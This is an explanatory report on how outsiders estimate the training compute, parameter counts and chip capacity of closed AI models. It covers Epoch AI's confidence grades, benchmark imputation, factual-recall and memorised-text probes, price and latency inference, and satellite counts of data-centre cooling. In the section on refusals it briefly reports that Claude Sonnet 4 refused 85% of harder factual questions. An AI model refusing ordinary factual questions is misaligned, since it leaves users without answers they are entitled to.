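According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch has since June 2024 defined its Confident (3x), Likely (10x) and Speculative (31x) grades as 90% confidence intervals. If the grades are well calibrated, about one true value in ten lies outside the stated range. Epoch describes Confident records on its public database page as "accurate within a factor of 3x", which sounds more certain than a 90% interval.

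Epoch AI's confidence grade depends on how much the estimator had to assume. If only the utilisation is missing, the usual range of 30–50% changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most, and Epoch still grades the entry Confident. The developers of MedBERT, a language model for medical records, reported using one V100 chip for a week, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster specialised circuits. Those two unknowns could together change the estimate by a factor of 4, and Epoch gives this as an example of what might lower a grade to Likely. An entry becomes Speculative when even the hardware and training time are guesses from credible ranges. Sometimes the developer has said only that training took "months" or that the data came to "trillions" of tokens.

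Taken literally, the Speculative grade means that GPT-4 used between about 7e23 and 6.5e26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is roughly what DeepMind used for Gopher in 2021, and the top is above Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which came out more than two years after GPT-4. Hardly anyone who follows the field would take either end seriously. Epoch applies these broad grades to thousands of models, and the range is probably too wide for a model as widely discussed as GPT-4. It may be too narrow for an obscure model, and nobody can tell how often, because checking would require the true values, which developers are withholding.

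### The 33 models above 1e25 FLOP

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it thinks passed 1e25 FLOP. A version that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 entries, of which Epoch marks 9 high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. For 8 of the speculative entries, it gives no figure, only reasons to think that the model passed the threshold. For example, it lists OpenAI's video generator Sora because Sora outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 1e25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more chips than Meta's project seemed to need.

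Only one of the 25 figures on the list, Inflection's 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2, is a total that the developer stated outright. Another six high-precision entries come from multiplying parameters by tokens. They include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch made the estimate. For the other two high-precision entries, xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, Epoch relied on training time, available hardware and statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. Grok-3's 4.6e26 FLOP is the highest figure on the list, and much of the evidence for it comes from people who had an interest in making it look big.

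Most of the low-precision figures rest at least partly on benchmark scores, while others are based on training costs. Epoch estimated Mistral Large's training compute from its known training cost and a cloud company's rental prices. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch estimated a ninefold range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

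An estimate for one model can also depend on the estimate for another. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, but didn't give the number of operations. Applying that percentage to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 gives 8.4e24 FLOP, which would have kept Inflection-2.5 off the list. Epoch instead entered 1.0e25, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 beat Inflection-2 on many tests and so probably used at least as much compute. That's a sensible guess, but the 40% could have been usable if OpenAI had published GPT-4's compute. Without that, any error in the GPT-4 leak would carry over into a figure calculated from the 40%.

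Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate low-precision on its list of models above 1e25 FLOP but Speculative in its documentation. It also names another 22 models that it thinks fell below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. The count of 33 models above the threshold could therefore be off by quite a lot in either direction, though nearly all of the list's compute estimates are probably within a factor of a few of the true values.

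### How the estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 move

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The list of 33 includes it at 6.4e25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's figure, among models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. For a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch used the hardware method, explaining that it had more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate. It estimated that training took 90 to 165 days.

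Epoch used those inputs to estimate cost, but they also imply a FLOP figure. The smallest cluster, shortest time and 30% utilisation give about 9e25 FLOP, while the largest cluster, longest time and 50% utilisation give 7e26. The middle of the ranges gives roughly 2e26 to 3e26, which is three to five times the 6.4e25 on the list. Even the lowest combination is well above the listed figure. Epoch's data can therefore put GPT-4.5 above or below 1e26 FLOP, depending on the method.

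The hardware estimate could also be wrong, because counting the chips at Goodyear could miss training chips elsewhere or include chips that were doing other work. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute the model needed "was not available as part of one cluster".

The choice of GPT-4.5 estimate affects the comparison with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than its predecessor, which would be a first for a GPT model. Estimates put GPT-5 at about 5e25 FLOP. That is about a fifth less than the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5, a difference far too small to trust when even a Confident estimate can be off by a factor of 3. It is 75% or more below the hardware-based figure, a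 difference that a reader could reasonably believe.

Epoch also argues that OpenAI had found that extra training after the pretraining stage improved models much more cheaply than a bigger pretraining run, and that it had rivals to catch up with and too little time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP, the next step in OpenAI's old pattern, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. This makes a smaller GPT-5 quite plausible. But Transformer's article is weak as separate confirmation, because its author discloses using the Epoch piece as a key source and helping to copy-edit it.

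### Compute outside the final training run

Charts of training compute leave out the experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models that come before the final run. Epoch AI estimated that final runs accounted for roughly a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. Investor documents that journalists had seen put the company's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research figure spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year spread and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million. If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%. The documents dated from September 2024, so part of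 the year was a projection, and Epoch warns against treating them as completely reliable.

Two other companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of each company's final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
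|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending column for the two Chinese companies comes from their own filings, but the last column is still an estimate because Denain and Wu converted FLOP to dollars by running the hardware formula in reverse. They divided each model's compute by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 15–35%, then multiplied the resulting hours by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo 02, the share falls to about 12%, but this is a low estimate because the total still includes spending on the model's experiments.

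Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can copy what has worked for others and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies to compare, they draw no conclusion. They also point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs and debugging, so the final run's share of total FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

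DeepSeek's well-known training cost covers only the final run, but people took it for the whole cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies a total of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. According to the same passage, this excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. If the final run used a tenth to a fifth of DeepSeek's research computing, as at the other companies, the full cost was roughly $28 million to $56 million, but DeepSeek hasn't published a figure.

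GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that the final run's share of compute stays constant over time, as it would need to for final runs to give a reliable trend line. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that developing it probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's research and development spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A chart of final runs would therefore show OpenAI scaling down in a year when its computing budget for research nearly doubled. Serving users takes additional compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts this at roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

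### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

What counted as the final run was fairly clear as long as nearly all the compute went into pretraining. After pretraining its model and extending it to handle longer texts, DeepSeek used 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, for the remaining training. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

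That changed from about September 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which they train with a lot of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems and its parameters are adjusted according to whether its answers were right. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. It also cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon catch up with pretraining compute, and Epoch thought in September 2025 that the pace couldn't last much more than a year.

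For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute used both to generate the model's attempts and to update the model on them. Generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes the usual six, so the total is at least 8 × parameters × generated tokens. Outsiders can use this formula only if they know how many tokens the model generated during training, which developers publish even less often than the size of their pretraining data.

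Shen and colleagues tested many ways of dividing compute between the stages, using chess-playing models small enough to make this practical. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Chess models differ greatly from GPT-5, and the largest in the study had only a billion parameters. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that big developers will put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning, the stage where compute is hardest to count.

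The hardware method is also less reliable for runs with a lot of reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Applying the usual 30–50% utilisation to such a run will overstate the FLOP by an uncertain amount. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI allowed for reinforcement learning compute of anywhere from 1% to 30% of the underlying model's compute.

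Compute figures also depend on which training stages they include. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column when developers describe a stage as fine-tuning, while Denain and Wu counted pretraining and post-training together. The choice hardly mattered when the later stages were 1% of the total, but it will change the figure by a factor of two if they reach half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But DeepSeek reports that V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, so it isn't obvious which compute to attribute to which model.

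Synthetic data raises the same problem on a larger scale. A developer can have a large model write text or solve problems, then train a smaller model on the output. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. The spending estimates above do not count the cost of generating synthetic data as part of the final run.

The larger model may even belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The resources Anthropic used to train Claude do not appear in MiniMax's filings or in an estimate of MiniMax's training compute.

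## Inferring compute and model size from a model's answers, price and speed

For many closed models, outsiders have neither the token count nor the chip-hours that the usual calculations need, so researchers work from what users can observe. They estimate training compute from a model's test scores, and the number of parameters from the facts it can recall and the price and speed of the service. All of these depend partly on the model's size or training compute. Researchers measure the strength of these relationships among open-weight models and then apply the result to closed ones.

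### Training compute from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so when Epoch AI has no better evidence, it estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation.

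The staff first collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute they know. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, since weak models score near chance and strong ones approach full marks. They then use each curve to find the compute that would normally produce a closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across the model's benchmarks, so one unusually good or bad result makes little difference.

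Seven of the compute figures on the list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP come entirely from this method: Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6e25 each), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2e25), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus (3.6e25 each), GPT-4o (3.8e25) and GPT-4.5 (6.4e25). The figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 are based on both benchmark scores and hardware details.

Epoch AI tested the method on seven models whose compute it knew, refitting the curves without them and estimating their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, and five of the seven were too high. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP against a true 3.8e25, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6e24 against a true 1.0e24, or 4.6 times the true figure. DeepSeek had designed that model to be economical, so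 its scores were better than its compute would suggest.

An error of average size could put Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro below 1e25 FLOP. The test was also small and included only one model above that threshold, Llama 3 405B, so it could not check an estimate as high as the one for GPT-4.5. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has some outside support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", much the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the imputed figure is near the middle of the range that Epoch AI worked out from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost. But the top of that range is nine times the bottom, so this is only mild confirmation.

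The main bias comes from algorithmic progress. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate a newer model's compute. Epoch AI reduced the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It still chose not to estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

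Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that among open-weight models with the same number of parameters, GPQA scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month and MMLU scores by about 0.6 points. Part of that rise may come from extra compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text. But scores rise fast enough that anyone estimating a new model's compute from its scores needs recent reference models with known compute. Without them, estimates for the newest models will tend to be too high.

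Imputation also fails for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 works through many intermediate steps before it answers, so part of its score comes from compute used while answering, which imputation would wrongly attribute to training. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It says only that the two OpenAI models probably build on models at least as capable as GPT-4o, and Google's on one at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the method is mainly useful for models from 2024 and early 2025.

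Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because they were calculated by assuming that relationship. GPT-4o's point lies close to the curves because its compute was estimated from them. For GPT-4.5, the estimate based on hardware details is three to five times the one based on scores. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 scored well below what the curves predict for that much compute, which would be important evidence about whether larger training runs are still worthwhile. A plot using the imputed figure would not show this shortfall. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude imputed values from such studies and identifies them in a column of its database.

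### Parameters from stored facts

Developers can make a model better at reasoning without making it larger. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, argues that a model does have to be larger to know more facts. Nobody can work out from general knowledge that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, so a model that reliably answers questions about such facts must have stored them. Studies he cites suggest that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that answers more of these questions correctly should therefore have more parameters.

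Li released his test in April 2026 and revised it in July. Its 1,400 questions are split into seven tiers of 200. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask about the work of computer scientists, many of them obscure. A question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. It goes into the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model gets it right and the third doesn't, and the seventh tier holds questions that all six get wrong. Another AI model marks the answers, and the tested model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers.

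After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). To size a closed model, Li solves the equation for the number of parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, and (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 is 3.67, so the estimate is 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4.7 trillion. Because the scale is logarithmic, the estimate is very sensitive to the score, and one extra percentage point raises it by about 16%.

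To check the line, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%, and the 90% band is a factor of 3.2 either way. However, he had already excluded open models that refused too many questions or whose later training had damaged their recall. An outsider can see whether a closed model refuses many questions, but has no good way to tell how much its later training has damaged its recall, so the band may not apply to it.

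Some of the errors in his full results are much larger than the band. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored like a model with 1.5 trillion. Hermes 3 405B, which Nous Research made by further training a Llama model, scored like one with 22 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored like a 181-billion model with reasoning off and a 2.2-trillion model with reasoning on.

### How the scoring rule changed the estimates

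The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly online. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

One was in the scoring. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Small models guess wrongly so often on the hard tiers that some of their tier scores should have been negative, but Li's code raised these to zero, although his paper said it didn't. This lifted the small models' scores and flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same gap in score corresponds to a much bigger gap in size, so the size estimates for the strongest models rose sharply. Without the floor at zero, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815.

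The other problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some, for example, asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% band from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC warned readers not to treat 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate either. They took the drop as evidence that the method is sensitive to its user's choices.

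Li agreed. He replied that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. He listed the estimates that other reasonable choices gave for GPT-5.5, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

The July revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, which removes the question of negative scores, and reports bands instead of single numbers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, about half of the first figure and three times the corrected one. Li chose to have no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust, which is a sensible way to avoid tuning the answer but doesn't show that the answer is right. With the floor at zero, R² stays between 0.91 and 0.94 whatever the penalty, so the fit to open models can't be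 used to choose one. The penalty makes a big difference to the estimates for closed models. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 comes out at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a full point off for each wrong answer, both come out at 1.2 trillion. The 3.2x band reflects the scatter around one fitted line and does not include the uncertainty about the scoring rule.

Among open models of the same size, factual recall has hardly changed since 2023. Li puts the change at 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The finding held up when Sturb and LawrenceC checked it in the first version's data, allowing for differences between developers and model families. An old calibration should therefore remain usable for newer models, which is an advantage over benchmark imputation.

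### Parameters from memorised books

Nearly every developer trains on text from the web, which contains many copies of *Hamlet* and the Bible. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) compares models by giving them fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 well-known texts and asking for the next word. Larger models answered correctly more often. The test sampled 100 places in each text for each of six fragment lengths and worded the request in five ways. With four obscure texts included for comparison, each model had to answer about 123,000 prompts.

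That gives 444 accuracy figures per model. Nikolić compressed them into a single index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of figures that varies most between models. He then fitted a curve relating the index to the sizes of 19 open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of them "dense", meaning that they use every parameter on every token. R² was 0.95, and when he left out each model in turn, the curve fitted to the others predicted its size to within a factor of 2. Hermes 3 405B was one of the 19, so the later training that ruined its score on the fact test seems to have left its memory of famous books largely intact.

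The curve doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić can't tell which closed models are of this kind, so he gives only lower bounds. Each bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly beats in a text-by-text comparison, whichever is larger.

All the bounds held when he tested them on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, but they were often far too low, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true size. One of the models has 176 billion parameters, but the curve gave 302 billion, so its bound held only because he had halved that estimate.

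The table compares some of the revised estimates from stored facts with the bounds from memorised texts. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the estimates are for versions with reasoning turned on, while the bounds are for versions with it turned off.

| Model | Estimate from stored facts | 90% band | Lower bound from memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion | not tested |
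| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion–2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74–753 billion | not tested |

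The two sets of figures are consistent, mostly because the bounds are so low. The bound rules out part of the band only for Sonnet 4.6.

Nikolić's results don't support his suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. He bases it on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all having a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, but equal lower bounds don't imply equal sizes, especially when the true size may be nine times the bound. The three models share that bound because they all clearly beat Command A, a 111-billion-parameter open model from Cohere, but not the next largest of his 19 reference models, at 124 billion. Similarly, the bound for Sonnet 4.6 is 405 billion because he had no larger dense model to compare it with.

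### Refusals, training data and mixture-of-experts design

Refusals can badly distort an estimate, as they do for Claude Sonnet 4. Li found that it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15% and tended to guess when it didn't know. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%, which on his line correspond to about 49 billion parameters for Sonnet 4 and about 1.1 trillion for its predecessor. Anthropic is very unlikely to have shrunk the model more than 20-fold, and Nikolić gives Sonnet 4 a lower bound of 405 billion. Li says his figures for models that refuse a lot are also lower bounds. His estimates for the Opus series fall from 1.6 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, probably at least partly because of more cautious behaviour.

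Refusals matter less when a model only has to predict the next word of a famous text. The two methods disagree about whether size rose or fell between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5. The estimate from stored facts is that the newer model is roughly a third of the older one's size, while the bound from memorised texts rises from 35 to 49 billion. The memorised texts are probably the better guide here, but they would make a model look smaller if its developer had trained it to stop reciting books, perhaps for copyright reasons, or had specialised it heavily in writing code.

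Training data can make an estimate too high or too low. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 358 billion parameters but scored like a model with 1.1 trillion on the fact test. How often a fact appears in the training text strongly affects whether a model learns it, and 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists. Training on a lot of technical writing could therefore make a model look larger than it is. One reader of the post by Sturb and LawrenceC expects underestimates to grow, because developers have little commercial reason to teach models very obscure facts.

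Nikolić assumes that popular texts are about equally common in every developer's data. His evidence is that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). For the four obscure texts it was only 0.43, though rankings of four items vary a lot by chance. The high correlation for the 37 texts suggests that developers use a similar mix of texts, but not that they include each text equally often. If one developer's data contained every classic twice as often as its rivals' data, its model would recall the classics better but the ranking would be the same.

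For mixture-of-experts models, a method could be measuring either total or active parameters. Li found that total parameters predict these models' scores better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, which makes sense if the facts are spread across the whole model. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the difference is much smaller in terms of prediction error. In the first version, the median error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. Mixture-of-experts models did slightly better than dense models of the same total size on the fact test, but 15 of the 16 that Nikolić tested on memorised texts did worse, some by a lot. The two kinds of recall evidently don't depend on size in the same way.

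### Parameters from price, speed and latency

To produce each token, the chips that run a model read its active parameters from memory and do about two operations per parameter. A larger model is therefore slower or needs more chips, and costs more to run. Outsiders can observe the price per token, the tokens per second, and the latency (the wait before the first token). They assume a type of chip and a way of running the model on it, then look for the model size that fits these observations.

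Outsiders have to assume values that the developer doesn't publish, and Li puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 2 or more. One is the batch size, the number of users' requests the chips handle together. The chips read the parameters once for the whole batch, so a bigger batch makes each token cheaper but each user's answer slower. An outsider who guesses the wrong batch size will therefore get the wrong model size. Another unknown is how many bits each parameter takes up. A chip can read twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so a model stored in 16 bits could run at the same speed as one twice as large stored in 8. Prices also include a profit margin that outsiders don't know, and a company trying to win customers may charge less than its costs.

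Nikolić also calls estimates from price and speed unreliable. He and Li were both proposing an alternative, but the criticism is fair. Li concedes that his own 90% band is wider than the usual error of those estimates.

Two 2026 findings in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* make the method look even harder. In September it reported that the wait for the first token grows with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Doubling a long prompt would roughly quadruple the wait for the GPT-5.6 models and double it for the Claude models, so no single formula can estimate size from latency for both. In November it reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips had grown 2.6x. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work. If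 that gain applied evenly, someone using year-old assumptions would estimate an unchanged model at little more than half its real size.

The clearest measurement of the error comes from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a timing method on 32 open-weight models. For those with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by about 53% on average. An error of that size could put a 100-billion-parameter model at 47 or 153 billion, which is roughly the factor of 2 that other researchers expect. The 53% figure assumes that a separate estimate of one internal dimension of the model is accurate, so the error in practice is probably larger.

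A model's speed depends mainly on its active parameters, while the number of facts it stores depends more on its total parameters. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, a correct estimate of the active count and a correct estimate of the total could differ by a factor of 18. Size estimates for a closed model are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same count.

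### From parameters to training compute

All these methods are calibrated or tested on open-weight models, and the largest closed models are probably larger than any of those. The largest reference model was trained with 3.8e25 FLOP for benchmark imputation, and had 1.6 trillion parameters for stored facts and 405 billion for memorised texts. Estimates above those sizes assume that the same curve continues. GPT-4 offers a rough check, although OpenAI has never published its size. Li lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, while his line gives about 620 billion, which is 2.9 times lower. If the 1.8 trillion is right, the error is just inside his 90% band.

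Even an accurate parameter count would not be enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens. Among open models whose developers publish both total and active parameter counts, the active share ranges from about 3% for Trinity Large to 16% for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters in total and falls within these ranges, its training compute was between about 1.4e25 and 1.8e26 FLOP. Including the 3.2x band on the parameter count widens the range to between 4e24 and 6e26 FLOP, from well below the European Union's 1e25 threshold to more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. These figures exclude compute for reinforcement learning, and calculating that would require another token count that developers rarely publish.

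## Counting chips, power and data centres

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, even when a developer keeps the size of its models secret. They need permits, and they give off so much heat that their cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Chip makers also report their revenue to investors every quarter. Epoch AI combines this evidence to estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing capacity.

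AI developers control much less of the evidence on chips, power and data centres than of their own training records, so it is the closest the field has come to independent measurement. But it measures computing capacity, while most charts of AI progress plot training runs.

### From a building's cooling to its chips

Epoch AI's staff learn of most data centres through the news, company announcements or older databases, but sometimes they have to search. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch's data-centre database, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

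Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Staff count the cooling units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They then estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Three more steps lead to a chip count:

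IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

chips = IT power / power per installed chip

H100-equivalents = chips × speed per chip / speed of an H100

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw at once. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the power for the server and other equipment around it, about 1,450 watts in total for an H100. The speeds are peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic, 1.979e15 operations per second for an H100.

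Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains. If the owner hasn't said, Epoch assumes that it installed the kinds of chip it had bought about three months earlier. By Epoch's figures, 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which would have the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. Assuming the wrong generation would therefore change the capacity estimate by a factor of 1.8, even if the power estimate were perfect.

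### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

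They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when fans are moving. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

The other inputs don't come from the images. In its database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that the equipment racks are 76% full, the occupancy rate for the wider Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which the three running buildings account for 170 MW. From Huawei's estimated chip sales four months earlier, Cottier and Bye inferred that those buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out to roughly 1,500 watts per chip. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. The 910Cs are therefore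 equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, nearly a fourfold range. The occupancy rate is a weak point because Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbours. Cottier and Bye also checked that the site would have taken a believable share of all the 910C chips available, about 11%. But they took the total from the same Epoch sales estimates they had used to choose the chips, so the check could detect only a large error.

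Their main finding would hold even with an error this large. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and would have only about 12% at the top of the interval. Epoch expects the fourth building to start running around 22 December 2026, which would raise Horinger's capacity to about 104,000 H100-equivalents.

Colossus 2 is the largest single site by computing capacity, a record that has changed hands often. xAI's Colossus 1 held it in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have held it since. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

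### How far off the estimates can be

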